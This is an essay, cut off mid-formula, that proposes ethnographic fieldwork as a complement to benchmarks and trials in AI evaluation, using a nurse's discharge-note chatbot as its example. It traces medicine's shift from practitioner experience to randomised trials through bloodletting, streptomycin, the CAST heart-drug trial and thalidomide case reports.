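# Ethnographic observation of AI in use as a complement to benchmarks, and the comparison with medicine

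## Benchmarks, controlled trials and ethnography

Ethnography is research in which an observer spends extended time where people live or work and records what they do, say and mean. The method is closely associated with anthropology, and some researchers now use it to study people who build or work with artificial intelligence (AI). Developers and buyers of AI models mostly rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Less often, they use controlled trials, which assign people or cases to different conditions, usually at random, and compare the results. According to one argument, these methods lose everyday knowledge of how people use the models, as medicine supposedly lost what its practitioners knew when it turned to experiment. The proposal, called deployment ethnography here, is to send trained observers to places where an AI system is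 in ordinary use, without breaching the users' privacy.

The comparison with medicine is a hypothesis, but recent papers do make the complaint about benchmarks. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) write that arguably the biggest weakness of benchmarking is that it cannot account for how people interpret AI output and act on it. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly says that benchmarks provide little evidence about how people take up AI tools, work around them or ignore them. These criticisms are not a reason to abandon benchmarks. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), which takes automated driving as its main example, calls them essential for measuring progress under controlled conditions and says further evidence is needed once a system is in use.

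One hypothetical example is enough to compare the methods. A nurse on a hospital ward uses a chatbot to draft discharge notes, which tell patients and their family doctors what happened in hospital, which medicines to take and what to watch for. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learnt from a great deal of text to write replies. The nurse reads the draft, changes it and signs it. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a similar real system, which a team at Taipei Medical University built into the software that nurses use for handover notes at three hospitals in Taiwan.

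### How a benchmark score comes about

Building a benchmark involves collecting cases, deciding what a good answer contains and working out how to score each output numerically. Schwartz and colleagues explain that most benchmarks for text-writing models score a single request and reply. Evaluators often use another language model to mark the answers, because there are too many for people to mark by hand. The results then go on a leaderboard.

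For clinical notes the marking can work as in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026). The benchmark has 823 cases, 736 of them from real clinical encounters. For each case two clinicians independently wrote a rubric, a list of things the note should contain, with a weight for the clinical importance of each. A language model checks the note against the list. In the simplest version of such a score, with $w_i$ for the weight of criterion $i$ and $m_i$ equal to 1 if the note meets it and 0 if not,

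$$S = 100 \cdot \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Suppose the nurse's patient is going home on a new blood thinner, and the rubric gives 5 points for the dose, 3 for the date of the follow-up visit and 2 for plain wording. A draft with the right dose and plain wording but no date gets 7 of 10 points, or 70%.

The team also checked the rubrics. Clinicians picked a best and a worst note for the case, and a rubric counted as valid only if the lowest of three scores for the best note exceeded the highest of three for the worst. This is a sensible way to catch a useless rubric, but it doesn't show that a patient is better off with a note that scores 90% than with one that scores 80%.

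The choice of scoring rule can change which model a benchmark ranks first. *DischargeSim* (2025), a benchmark for the conversation and paperwork at the end of a hospital stay, scores summaries by their overlap with reference texts, by the ratings of a model acting as judge, and by how well a simulated patient answers questions after reading them. Llama 3.1-70B led on overlap and GPT-5-mini led on the other two measures, so a hospital choosing between them would have picked a different model depending on which measure it used. Both models are now old, but the lesson about scoring still applies.

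The nurse's hospital can use a benchmark to find out how good a model's drafts are on a given set of cases, and whether another model's are better. The nurse takes no part in the test, and the marking scheme may not reflect what nurses know. Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* reports that the computer scientist Deborah Raji and colleagues argue that medical benchmarks rest on physicians' knowledge and don't properly represent information from nurses and other staff.

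### How a trial isolates a cause

If the hospital starts using the chatbot and nurses then spend five minutes less per patient on notes, the chatbot may be the reason. But the month may also have been quiet, or the nurses who volunteered to try the chatbot may have been the fastest typists.

A controlled trial addresses these rival explanations by assigning people at random. Each nurse has two possible charting times for a given patient, $Y(1)$ with the chatbot and $Y(0)$ without it, and nobody can observe both under the same circumstances. But if chance decides who gets the chatbot, the two groups will have roughly the same mix of fast and slow nurses, and of keen and reluctant ones. Quiet months affect both groups alike. The difference between the two group averages then estimates $E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$, the average effect of having the chatbot, and the estimate gets more precise as the groups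 get larger.

NYU Langone, a health system in New York, plans a similar trial. It will switch on a tool that drafts summaries of hospital stays for some clinicians and not for others, and measure note quality and time spent charting, according to *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* in Becker's Hospital Review. Researchers can also run the comparison away from the ward. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 test cases in a virtual record system, both with and without AI drafts. This setup gives researchers tight control over the cases but leaves out much of what makes a real shift difficult.

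A trial gives the nurse's hospital an average. If half the nurses save ten minutes per note and the other half lose four, the average saving is three minutes, even though no nurse saves that amount. Analysts can split the results by age, ward or experience, but only by characteristics that someone thought to record beforehand.

### What an ethnographer does in a day

An ethnographer first needs permission to observe. *The potential and pitfalls of narrative elicitation in person‐centred care* describes how an observer obtained it on a Swedish hospital ward in 2017. Two ward managers and two experienced nurses helped him gain access. On each of his 13 days there, he joined the staff meeting before the shift, explained who he was and stayed for the whole shift. When a new patient arrived, he asked the nurse whether he could watch the admission interview, and then he and the nurse asked the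 patient. Two patients refused, so he did not watch their interviews. He saw 14 interviews in all, which suggests how slow this kind of research is.

Ethnographers can't write everything down as it happens, so they jot down words and phrases on the spot and expand them into full field notes within hours, before the details fade. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed this routine with a university team building a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. Over 12 weeks, the first author spent 70.8 hours observing and sorted each day's notes under fixed headings such as decision points, rationales and tensions. The researchers asked informal questions right after a meeting or disagreement, while people still remembered why they had acted as they did. They also recorded their developing interpretations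 in a weekly memo, and reread the memos to check whether those interpretations had drifted.

The notes then need coding, which means labelling passages and grouping the labels into themes. *Guidelines and mindlines*, a study that observed 2,082 medical consultations in Tanzania, coded its notes every day into broad categories drawn from the notes themselves. The practical advantage of coding daily rather than at the end is that one day's labels can change what the observer looks for the next day.

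Once a theme appears, a careful ethnographer looks for cases that contradict it. Suppose the notes suggest that nurses sign the chatbot's drafts unread when the ward is full. The observer should then look for a nurse who reads every line on a full ward, and for one who signs drafts unread on a quiet day. Either would mean the theme needs revising. This search is probably the closest thing ethnography has to a test, and a study that skips it deserves less trust.

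An observer beside the nurse might see that she deletes the paragraph on diet from every draft, or that she has taped to her monitor a handwritten list of drugs the chatbot mixes up. The observer could find out why by asking her a question or two. A survey might miss all this. *I know I shouldn't but …*, a study of nurses' workarounds with electronic medication systems, explains that workarounds may break official policy, and that nurses who are used to solving problems alone may not recognise their solutions as workarounds or think them worth mentioning. The researchers therefore observed nurses in six units at two hospitals, on all shifts and every day of the week.

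### Tacit knowledge, thick description and external validity

The taped list is practitioner knowledge, which people gain by doing a job and much of which is unwritten. The nurse could explain the list if asked, but other things she knows would be harder to explain. She may glance at a draft and sense that it is wrong for this patient before she can say which line is wrong.

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person can use but cannot fully put into words. The term comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose best-known example is a cyclist who keeps her balance without knowing how. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) explains this by a difference in attention. The cyclist attends to the ride as a whole and relies on many small muscular acts to keep it going. If she turns her full attention to those acts, she can no longer ride. Polanyi thought medical diagnosis worked the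 same way. Students can read about the symptoms of a disease in a textbook, but what they read is useless to them until they have learnt to apply it at the bedside.

Thick description is an account of an action that includes the context that gives it meaning. Geertz (1973), in *The Interpretation of Cultures*, took the phrase from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, along with Ryle's example of two boys who each rapidly contract the right eyelid, one because of a twitch and the other to wink at a friend. A camera would record the same movement twice, and Geertz held that the ethnographer's job is to describe the difference. A thin description of the nurse's case would say that she deleted the paragraph on diet. A thick one would add that the patient's daughter does the cooking, that the nurse talked to her at the bedside that morning, and that a printed paragraph contradicting the conversation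 would only have led to a worried phone call. The software would record the same deletion if the nurse had merely been tidying up. *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025) applies the idea to AI testing by proposing that developers draw on people's lived experience to judge how their systems portray cultures.

External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the setting where it was obtained. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) discusses an example of poor external validity. Language models working alone from complete case descriptions named the right medical condition 95% of the time, but when people consulted the models in conversation, the figure was 34%. Trials can have the same problem, since a result from a large New York health system may not hold in a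 rural clinic. Ethnography is, if anything, more prone to it, because an observer usually covers only a few sites.

### Whether it works, and what people do with it

Whether a tool works on average is a separate question from what people do with it, but people easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other. If a trial found that charting time fell, a manager might conclude that nurses are using the drafts as intended, when they might be saving the time by signing without reading. An observer who sees many awkward workarounds on a ward might make the opposite mistake and decide the chatbot has failed, although it may still save time across the hospital.

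Some studies assess AI output without observing anyone using it. For *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital rated 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which of each pair a physician had written, and the total scores did not differ. This result is useful for judging the texts, but it doesn't show what a busy doctor would do with them. Even figures on use don't show why doctors leave a draft unused. The medical reference service epocrates summarised a study of 384 discharges in *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), reporting that physicians used the AI's text in their final note 57% of the time. In the remaining cases the draft may have been bad, or the doctor may have found it quicker to write from scratch, and a hospital would respond differently to each.

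Raman and colleagues make the related point that benchmark designers can replace tidy questions from doctors with messy ones from patients, and single exchanges with longer conversations, but that no benchmark can measure what a patient does after the conversation. To study that, Raman and colleagues propose behavioural experiments and randomised trials. Their argument therefore supports studying real behaviour, but leaves open whether ethnographers should do it.

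A single project can address both questions. In *Diagnostic accuracy evaluation of a point-of-care antigen test for SARS-CoV-2 and influenza*, a British team evaluated a rapid test's accuracy and also studied its use. Two researchers visited two general practices, where they watched three health professionals use the test, took field notes and talked with them about training and quality control.

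### What the claim depends on

The claim holds only if medicine lost something valuable when it turned to trials, AI evaluation is losing the same kind of thing, and fieldwork can recover it.

Henry (2006) argues in *Recognizing Tacit Knowledge in Medical Epistemology* that evidence-based medicine, the movement to base medical decisions on quantitative research, actively suppresses tacit knowledge as unreliable and biased. Henry worries mainly about managers, and grants that many physicians may hold a milder version of the doctrine. But this is an argument about the nature of knowledge, and to show that something valuable was lost, one would want cases where doctors stopped acting on useful knowledge or where patients did worse as a result. Some of what practitioners confidently believed was also wrong, and medicine is better off without it.

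"Losing" is a slightly odd word for what is happening in AI. Doctors had centuries of practice before the first modern trials, whereas chatbots arrived in a field that already relied on benchmarks. If knowledge of their use is missing, it was probably never collected. AI companies also have conversation logs, which older medicine lacked and which record what users and AI systems write to each other. An observer adds little if the logs already contain what matters. In the nurse's case, a log would include her request and the chatbot's draft, but not the list taped to her monitor or the changes she made after pasting the draft into the patient's record.

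Polanyi's own account gives reason to doubt that observation can recover tacit knowledge. He wrote that motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill but are always incomplete, and that nobody acquires a skill merely by learning its fragments. An observer's notes would presumably capture only part of the nurse's judgement. That may be enough for evaluation, since a hospital that learns she always deletes the diet paragraph can add a criterion to its benchmark without understanding everything she knows about her patients. The practices she could describe but never mentions should be easier to recover, provided she doesn't change them while being observed. A nurse who normally signs drafts without reading them may well start reading them when an observer is sitting next to her.

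## How medicine came to rank trials above practitioners' experience

In the eighteenth century, European physicians learnt about a case mostly by listening to the patient. They commonly explained illness as an imbalance of the humours, the four fluids that supposedly governed the body, and almost anything in a person's life might have upset the balance. *The reappearance of the sick man* (Gillam, 2016) describes a patient's circumstances, behaviour and life history as central to diagnosis and treatment. A written case history might cover diet, sleep, a recent bereavement and the weather as well as the fever that prompted the visit.

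From the 1770s, the Société Royale de Médecine in Paris collected reports from provincial doctors on the climate, water, food, occupations and diseases of their districts. Many of these doctors wrongly blamed fevers on miasma, bad air rising from swamps and filth, but the theory gave them a reason to look closely at how people lived.

These case histories and local reports are the closest thing older medicine had to an ethnographer's notes. They lost standing over the next two centuries for several reasons, some of them good.

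### Jewson's vanishing patient

The best-known account of the change comes from the sociologist Nicholas Jewson, who argued in 1976 that the "sick man", meaning the patient as a whole person, disappeared from medical knowledge between 1770 and 1870. He attributed this to changes in where patients were treated and whether they paid. Wealthy patients, treated at home, could choose among competing doctors and often knew nearly as much medicine as they did, so a doctor had to explain the illness in terms the patient would accept. The Paris hospitals after the French Revolution treated patients free of charge, and their doctors looked to one another for recognition. These doctors could examine bodies closely, dissect them after death and look for patterns across hundreds of cases, and they came to see each patient as a case of a disease. From the mid-nineteenth century, laboratory researchers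 went further and looked for disease in cells, which neither the patient nor the ordinary doctor could see.

Jewson's argument was highly abstract. Nicolson (2009) points out in *Nicholas Jewson and the disappearance of the sick man from medical cosmology* that Jewson cited no primary sources, and that historians began to test his claims properly only in the 1980s. They found that eighteenth-century physicians did sometimes examine patients physically, which Jewson had denied. But Mary Fissell's study of the Bristol Infirmary largely supported him. As surgeons took control of the hospital from its lay governors, they came to use its wards and patients for teaching. Nicolson concludes that Jewson's thesis has held up fairly well.

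Jewson did not claim that bedside medicine ended. Nicolson compares it to craft work, which survived the Industrial Revolution but was no longer the main way of making things. A country doctor in 1850 might still spend an hour hearing about a patient's life, but what he heard no longer counted for much as medical science.

### Louis and the bloodletting figures

Counting threatened the authority of doctors' impressions as well as patients' accounts. In the early nineteenth century the Paris physician François Broussais taught that all fevers came from inflamed organs, and he treated them with leeches. France imported 42 million leeches in 1833, according to *The bloodletting controversy*, by the epidemiologist Alfredo Morabia in the James Lind Library.

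Doctors who bled their patients had plenty of experience that seemed to support the practice. *Spirit of the Foreign Periodicals*, a journal digest from July 1835, reports five months of results from the wards of Jean-Baptiste Bouillaud, a follower of Broussais. Bouillaud bled his 26 pneumonia patients four or five times each on average, usually added leeches by the dozen, and lost only two. All six of his patients with tonsillitis recovered after a local bleeding and a few leeches. These results don't show that bleeding cured people, though anyone who worked on those wards could reasonably have believed it did. Tonsillitis usually clears up by itself, and Bouillaud had no similar group of unbled pneumonia patients for comparison.

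Pierre Louis, a physician who had spent years taking case notes and performing autopsies in Paris, compared pneumonia patients who were bled early with those bled later. He chose 77 patients who had all been healthy before they fell ill. If bleeding curbed the disease, the 41 whose bleeding began in the first four days should have done better than the 36 whose bleeding began between the fifth and ninth days. The early group's illness was about three days shorter on average, but 18 of the 41 died (44%), compared with 9 of the 36 (25%). Louis called this result "startling and apparently absurd".

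Louis's figures are weaker evidence against bloodletting than their reputation suggests. He had no unbled patients, so he could compare only early bleeding with late. The late group may have already survived the worst of the disease before anyone bled them. Louis looked for a difference in severity between the groups and found none, but he couldn't rule one out. He also noticed that the patients bled on the first day included nearly twice as many people over fifty as those bled later. Morabia's reanalysis gives a p-value of 0.07, meaning a gap at least this large would appear about 7 times in 100 if the timing made no difference.

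Louis himself continued to recommend bleeding for severe cases. Morabia finds Louis's influence on practice hard to assess, partly because Broussais's theories had already lost support. Louis's more lasting contribution was his method of comparing groups of patients that differ only in their treatment. He imagined taking 500 patients "indiscriminately" for one treatment and 500 for another. He still needed good bedside observation for this. When Morabia and a colleague showed Louis's description of a case to 43 modern chest physicians, all agreed with his definition of pneumonia.

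### Bernard's objection to averages

Many doctors disliked Louis's approach. In 1835 the French Academy of Sciences asked a commission to report on a statistical comparison of two treatments for bladder stones, cutting the stone out and crushing it inside the bladder. The members included Napoleon's surgeon Dominique-Jean Larrey and the physician François Double (Tröhler, 2020). The commission objected that statistics strip people of their individuality, whereas a doctor always treats a particular patient, and critics of evidence-based medicine still make much the same argument.

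The physiologist Claude Bernard sided with Louis's doubters, although he wanted medicine to become experimental. His *Introduction à l'étude de la médecine expérimentale* (1865) rejected the common objection that living bodies are too spontaneous for experiments. According to *Grounds for Comparison* (Lock and Nguyen, 2018), he hoped that researchers working on laboratory animals could create the circumstances for a comparison on purpose. Until then, physicians had mostly made comparisons in their minds, based on the cases they happened to have seen. Bernard therefore regarded hospitals as only the entrance to scientific medicine and the laboratory as its "true sanctuary" (quoted in Today in Science History).

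Bernard thought averages were nearly worthless. In the same book he made fun of a physiologist who collected urine from a railway-station urinal used by people of many nations and believed he could analyse the average European urine. He also discussed a surgeon who loses two in five patients after operating for stones. Bernard argued that the surgeon can't use that ratio to predict whether the next patient will live, and should find out why the patients died. Fundación Pfizer's *De lo universal a lo particular* lists Bernard and Double among the notable physicians who rejected the use of probability in medicine.

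The claim that medicine "turned to experiment" therefore combines two movements that disagreed. Bernard wanted to know how the body works and thought the right treatment would follow, while Louis wanted to know how many patients lived. Doctors in both camps relied less on patients' life stories, but they later disagreed sharply about what counts as proof that a drug works.

### Random allocation and the streptomycin trial

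Laboratories were producing powerful new drugs by the 1940s, and doctors needed a way to judge them. The British Medical Research Council set a pattern for doing so with its trial of the antibiotic streptomycin against tuberculosis, published in 1948. Its report explained that experience was a poor guide because the course of tuberculosis varies so much that some patients improve whatever their doctors do. For 15 years, doctors had made exaggerated claims for gold treatment based on such improvements.

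The council's researchers enrolled 107 young patients with severe tuberculosis in both lungs. Britain had too little streptomycin to treat everyone who might benefit, which made it easier to justify leaving some patients without it. The statistician Austin Bradford Hill used random numbers to decide which patients would receive the drug, and the researchers kept the assignments in sealed envelopes so that a doctor admitting a patient could neither know nor influence the treatment. Streptomycin and bed rest were given to 55 patients, and bed rest alone to the other 52. The specialists who read the X-rays didn't know which treatment a patient had received. After six months, 4 of the 55 patients given streptomycin had died, compared with 14 of the 52 given bed rest alone.

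Louis could never be sure that doctors hadn't bled the sickest patients first. The envelopes removed that doubt by taking the choice away from doctors. A trial has to exclude even good clinical judgement about whom to treat, because the better a doctor is at judging who will benefit from a drug, the more that judgement would distort the comparison.

Lock and Nguyen describe an operation for chest pain in which surgeons tied off an artery in the chest, believing this would send more blood to the heart. Patients often felt better afterwards. In 1959, researchers gave some patients only the incision, and these patients did at least as well as the others, so the surgeons had been wrong to credit the tied artery for the real improvement they had seen.

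### The 1962 law and the rule on case reports

Until 1962, American law required a drug company to show that a new drug was safe but not that it worked. Congress changed this after thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in many countries had given to pregnant women, turned out to cause severe birth defects. The new law, the Kefauver–Harris amendments, required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled investigations.

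The drug company Upjohn defended Panalba, a combination of two antibiotics that doctors had prescribed widely for years, by citing their acceptance of the drug as evidence that it worked. In 1970 a federal appeals court ruled that commercial success and wide acceptance by doctors were not substantial evidence.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, wrote the same principle into its rules. *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2010), the text of an FDA rule still in force, requires a study to permit a valid comparison with a control and take steps to reduce bias. Researchers should normally assign patients at random. The rule states that "isolated case reports, random experience" and reports without enough detail for scientific evaluation "will not be considered".

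That restriction appears in a paragraph about proving that a drug works, so it isn't a general ban on practitioner knowledge. Under the same paragraph, carefully documented studies without a control group can support the evidence from controlled ones and may yield valuable data on safety. Elsewhere in the rule, FDA accepts comparison with past patients where a drug's effect is obvious, and gives general anaesthetics as an example.

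The FDA gave individual cases a formal role in assessing drug safety. Its *New drug and antibiotic regulations* includes documented case reports in the human safety data for combination drugs, but calls for controlled studies to show that the ingredients work. The agency also required companies to report any serious, unexpected reaction within 15 working days. A case report can therefore prompt an investigation into harm even if it doesn't count as evidence that a drug works.

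FDA has since considered how many trials it needs, but it still wants one. Its June 2026 draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, gives a single well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence as the first route to meeting the standard.

### The 1992 manifesto and the evidence hierarchy

The drug law governed companies, but left doctors free to choose treatments on whatever grounds they liked. Evidence-based medicine aimed to change how doctors made those choices. A group led by Gordon Guyatt of McMaster University in Canada announced the movement in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1992. They wanted doctors to place less weight on intuition, unsystematic clinical experience and reasoning from how the body works, none of which they considered sufficient grounds for a decision.

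In 1992, the Evidence-Based Medicine Working Group gave the example of a junior doctor whose patient has just had a first seizure and wants to know whether he will have another. In the old style, she asks a senior colleague, who asks someone more senior still, and she passes the answer on. In the new style, she searches the medical literature, checks whether the best study she finds applies to her patient, and tells him his estimated risk. The group still valued experience, and wrote that clinical instincts, particularly in diagnosis, were a necessary part of becoming a competent doctor.

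The movement's ranking of evidence was blunter. In 1979, a Canadian task force on health check-ups had already placed the opinions of respected authorities in its lowest grade of evidence. Thornton (2006), in *Tacit knowledge as the unifying factor in evidence based medicine*, describes the familiar hierarchy. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of several randomised trials, are at the top, with descriptive studies lower down and respected authority at the bottom.

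Such a ranking makes sense for deciding whether a treatment works, because the methods near the top are better at ruling out rival explanations. It makes much less sense as a ranking of everything a doctor might need to know. A trial isn't a way to discover a new disease or to learn why a patient has stopped taking her tablets. The epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke has proposed a separate hierarchy for discovery, in roughly the reverse order.

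How far the movement itself confused these uses is open to dispute. Thornton quotes a later definition by David Sackett and colleagues, who described evidence-based medicine as the integration of research evidence with clinical expertise and patient values. He also says that, on one common interpretation, expertise counts for little because nobody can write it down as rules. He thinks research depends on unwritten skill too, so the hierarchy can't dispense with it. The official definition thus kept a place for the practitioner, though hospital managers who relied on the hierarchy might have overlooked it.

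### The heart drugs that seemed to work

The best evidence for ranking trials above practitioners' experience comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. Hospitals began monitoring heart rhythms continuously in the late 1960s. For the next two decades, according to *Diagnostic and prognostic significance of premature ventricular complexes*, doctors treated hospital patients for these beats without empirical evidence that it helped.

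Doctors had a plausible reason to prescribe encainide and flecainide, because the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, which seemed to lead to fatal rhythms. A doctor could see the improvement by comparing a patient's heart recordings from before and after treatment. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) reports manufacturers' estimates that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of the two drugs by April 1989.

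CAST began enrolling patients in 1987, after a pilot study of 500 patients. The investigators recruited people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. They first gave each patient one or more of three drugs to find one that suppressed the extra beats. By the end of March 1989, they had found one for 1,727 of 2,309 recruits (75%). They then randomly assigned these patients, whose treatment an ordinary doctor would have called a success, to an active drug or a placebo.

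The trial's safety board looked at the interim results that April. As the *Preliminary report* (1989) sets out, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of the 725 on placebo, after an average of ten months. The investigators stopped giving the two drugs. The final count, in *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* (1991), was slightly higher:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
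|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on placebo, or roughly one extra death for every 21 people treated. A single doctor was unlikely to notice the difference. A doctor with 20 such patients would expect one or two of them to die within ten months on the drugs, and one or none without them. Heart-attack survivors sometimes die suddenly anyway, so each death would have looked like a result of the disease. An ethnographer in the clinic would probably have missed the extra deaths too, and would have noted improved recordings and relieved patients.

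Philosophers disagree about what misled the doctors. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) describes two explanations. Jeremy Howick blames reasoning from physiology, which can be fatal when the mechanism is complicated and poorly understood. Bennett Holman blames the drug industry. He notes that the cardiologist Bernard Lown, a leading proponent of the theory about extra beats, had warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment. With company support, another cardiologist, Joel Morganroth, then steered an expert conference towards accepting that a drug could be approved if it suppressed extra beats. Companies also ran "seeding trials", which gave selected cardiologists experience of the drugs before they reached the market.

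If Holman is right, the companies had helped to create the clinical experience that seemed to support their products, so CAST was not simply a contest between trials and unbiased experience. Even so, that experience was a poor guide, since doctors had used the drugs for years without exposing either the bad theory or the marketing. The physiological evidence that Bernard favored was also unreliable here. It had supplied the theory, and it took a count of deaths, much as Louis had wanted, to show that acting on the theory killed people.

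CAST also weakens the argument that medicine's success with trials supports the use of benchmarks, because a benchmark score for an AI model is more like the count of extra heartbeats than like the trial that discredited it. The count was easy to measure and plausibly linked to survival, but the drugs reduced it while more patients died.

Doctors later made the opposite mistake and relied too heavily on a trial. The CAST investigators wrote that they didn't know whether their results applied to other kinds of patient. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors nevertheless extended the warning to many forms of heart disease that the trial had never studied. The trial was well run and had settled the matter for one group of patients, and its prestige led doctors to apply the answer to others.

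### Ethnography reached hospitals late

Hardly anyone practised ethnography as a method in the nineteenth century, so medicine could not have abandoned it then. Long fieldwork became standard for anthropologists only after Bronisław Malinowski published his study of the Trobriand Islanders in 1922, more than fifty years after the end of Jewson's period. The older case histories also differ from fieldwork because doctors wrote them about their own patients, who were often paying them, and no separate observer recorded what the doctor did.

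A few doctors came close. In 1848 the Prussian government sent the pathologist Rudolf Virchow to investigate a typhus epidemic in Upper Silesia. He spent about three weeks there and reported on the inhabitants' housing, food, schooling and poverty as well as the disease. But this was an official inquiry into an emergency, and such work was never a routine part of medical training.

Sociologists brought sustained observation into hospitals in the mid-twentieth century. Renée Fox published a study of a Boston research ward in 1959, and Rose Coser's *Life in the Ward* appeared in 1962, the same year as the drug law. *Life in the Hospital*, a later review, covers both Coser's book and *Sickness and Society*, in which Raymond Duff and August Hollingshead argued that bad communication between doctors and patients led to frequent misdiagnosis, especially of poor patients. The reviewer was convinced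 by the case for studying the social setting of treatment, and noted that scholars by then rarely cited either book.

Randomised trials and ethnographic fieldwork in hospitals developed in the same decades, so trials did not replace an established ethnographic tradition. Medicine built laws and institutions around trials, and critics can fairly fault it for neglecting the fieldwork.

### What medicine lost

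The clearest loss, which Jewson described, is that patients lost much of their say in what counted as an explanation of their illness. Gillam, a general practitioner, complains that doctors now check the computer template before listening to the patient. The misdiagnoses in *Sickness and Society* suggest that not listening can harm patients. But they don't show that patients were better off in 1750, when a doctor might listen to them for an hour and then bleed them. Patients and their families have also regained some authority. Nicolson remarks that the parent of a child with a rare disease may know more about it than most doctors.

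Attention to place is a more mixed case. Lock and Nguyen describe how Louis Pasteur's followers in the French colonies shifted their attention from climate and geography to the local people, whom they regarded as reservoirs of germs. Doctors were right to abandon miasma theory, but some curiosity about how people lived seems to have been lost too, although public health doctors kept much of it alive.

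Doctors were right to stop believing that seeing patients recover is enough to know that a treatment works. What happened to Bouillaud's pneumonia patients and to the 200,000 people on heart drugs is good reason never to return to that belief.

Most other forms of practitioners' knowledge lost rank but stayed in use. Doctors still write case reports, the FDA still collects them as warnings of harm, and doctors still rely on clinical judgement to diagnose a patient before any trial result can apply. McWhinney (1977), in *The naturalist tradition in general practice*, called observation of the natural course of disease the basic science of medicine, arguing that someone has to describe an abnormality before a laboratory can explain it. Medicine kept both ethnography and practitioners' knowledge. It rightly stopped accepting that knowledge as proof that treatments work, but then too often treated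 it as second-rate for purposes where a trial had nothing better to offer.

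## What fieldwork and case reports found after trials became the standard

Thalidomide, the sedative whose harms prompted the 1962 drug law, had already gone through a randomised trial. In 1960 Louis Lasagna, a physician at Johns Hopkins University and an outspoken advocate of controlled trials, published a placebo-controlled study of how different doses affected sleep. *Saving Marilyn* (Gaw, 2013) recounts that Lasagna was still calling thalidomide the safest sedative yet discovered in August 1962, when doctors in Europe had already reported several thousand birth defects. The company that hoped to sell the drug in America had part-funded the trial and hired Lasagna as an expert, which may explain some of his loyalty. But even an independent sleep study wouldn't have shown the harm to unborn children, which doctors discovered by looking at their own patients.

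### How a case report raises an alarm

According to the American teaching site EDSITEment, the Sydney obstetrician William McBride told Distillers, which sold thalidomide in Australia, in May 1961 that the drug was "extremely efficient" against morning sickness. Within weeks he had delivered a third malformed baby and was going through his patients' cards. He persuaded his hospital to stop using the drug, warned the company, and wrote to *The Lancet* in December.

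In a five-sentence letter, *Thalidomide and Congenital Abnormalities*, McBride (1961) wrote that about 1.5% of all babies have congenital abnormalities, but that he was seeing multiple severe abnormalities in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide. He didn't give the number of mothers or explain how he had counted them. He ended by asking whether any readers had seen the same thing.

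A case report depends on replies to that kind of question, because one doctor's run of bad cases may be chance. Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician who had been investigating on his own, replied under the same title (Lenz, 1962) and reported 52 malformed infants whose mothers had taken the drug under its German name, Contergan. *Thalidomide: an unanticipated adverse effect*, by the epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke in the James Lind Library, describes how Lenz got his first clue from the mother of a malformed baby, who had felt tingling and weakness in her hands and feet while taking the drug. He then worked out when in pregnancy the risk was greatest, and compared how often the defect occurred among users with the rate expected in the general population. Of 46 mothers whose babies had the characteristic limb defect, 41 had taken thalidomide, according to Sydney University Press. West Germany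 had thousands of affected babies, while East Germany had none.

The United States had very few because Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the FDA, rejected it as incomplete. She did so on day 58 of a 60-day period, after which the company could have started selling the drug. She thought the paperwork was inadequate, and her decision had little to do with either case reports or trials.

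This was a slow way to discover thalidomide's harm. The first affected child was probably born in December 1956, nearly five years before anyone linked the drug to birth defects. McBride's letter appeared after the makers had withdrawn the drug in Germany and Britain, so his and Lenz's earlier warnings, and the newspaper stories that followed, must have mattered more.

Vandenbroucke thinks doctors noticed the harm because the defect was striking and almost unheard of otherwise. The heart drugs tested in CAST caused deaths that looked like the result of the heart disease itself. Case reports are therefore good for detecting a harm that hardly ever happens without the drug, but poor for detecting an increase in a common one.

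A doctor who makes one correct observation can still be wrong later. McBride went on to claim that another morning-sickness drug, Debendox, caused birth defects, and in 1993 a medical tribunal found him guilty of scientific fraud.

### Drug-safety reporting

After thalidomide, governments set up systems to collect doctors' reports of suspected side effects. In Britain, doctors could send these to the regulator through the Yellow Card scheme. The FDA and the European Medicines Agency now run some of the largest databases of such reports. *Reporting patterns of adverse drug withdrawal events using individual case safety reports* (2026) gives the usual reasons for needing these databases: trials before approval are short, small and limited to a narrow range of patients.

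The arithmetic for rare harms is discouraging. If a drug causes a reaction in a proportion $p$ of patients, the chance that a trial giving it to $n$ people will include at least one case is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

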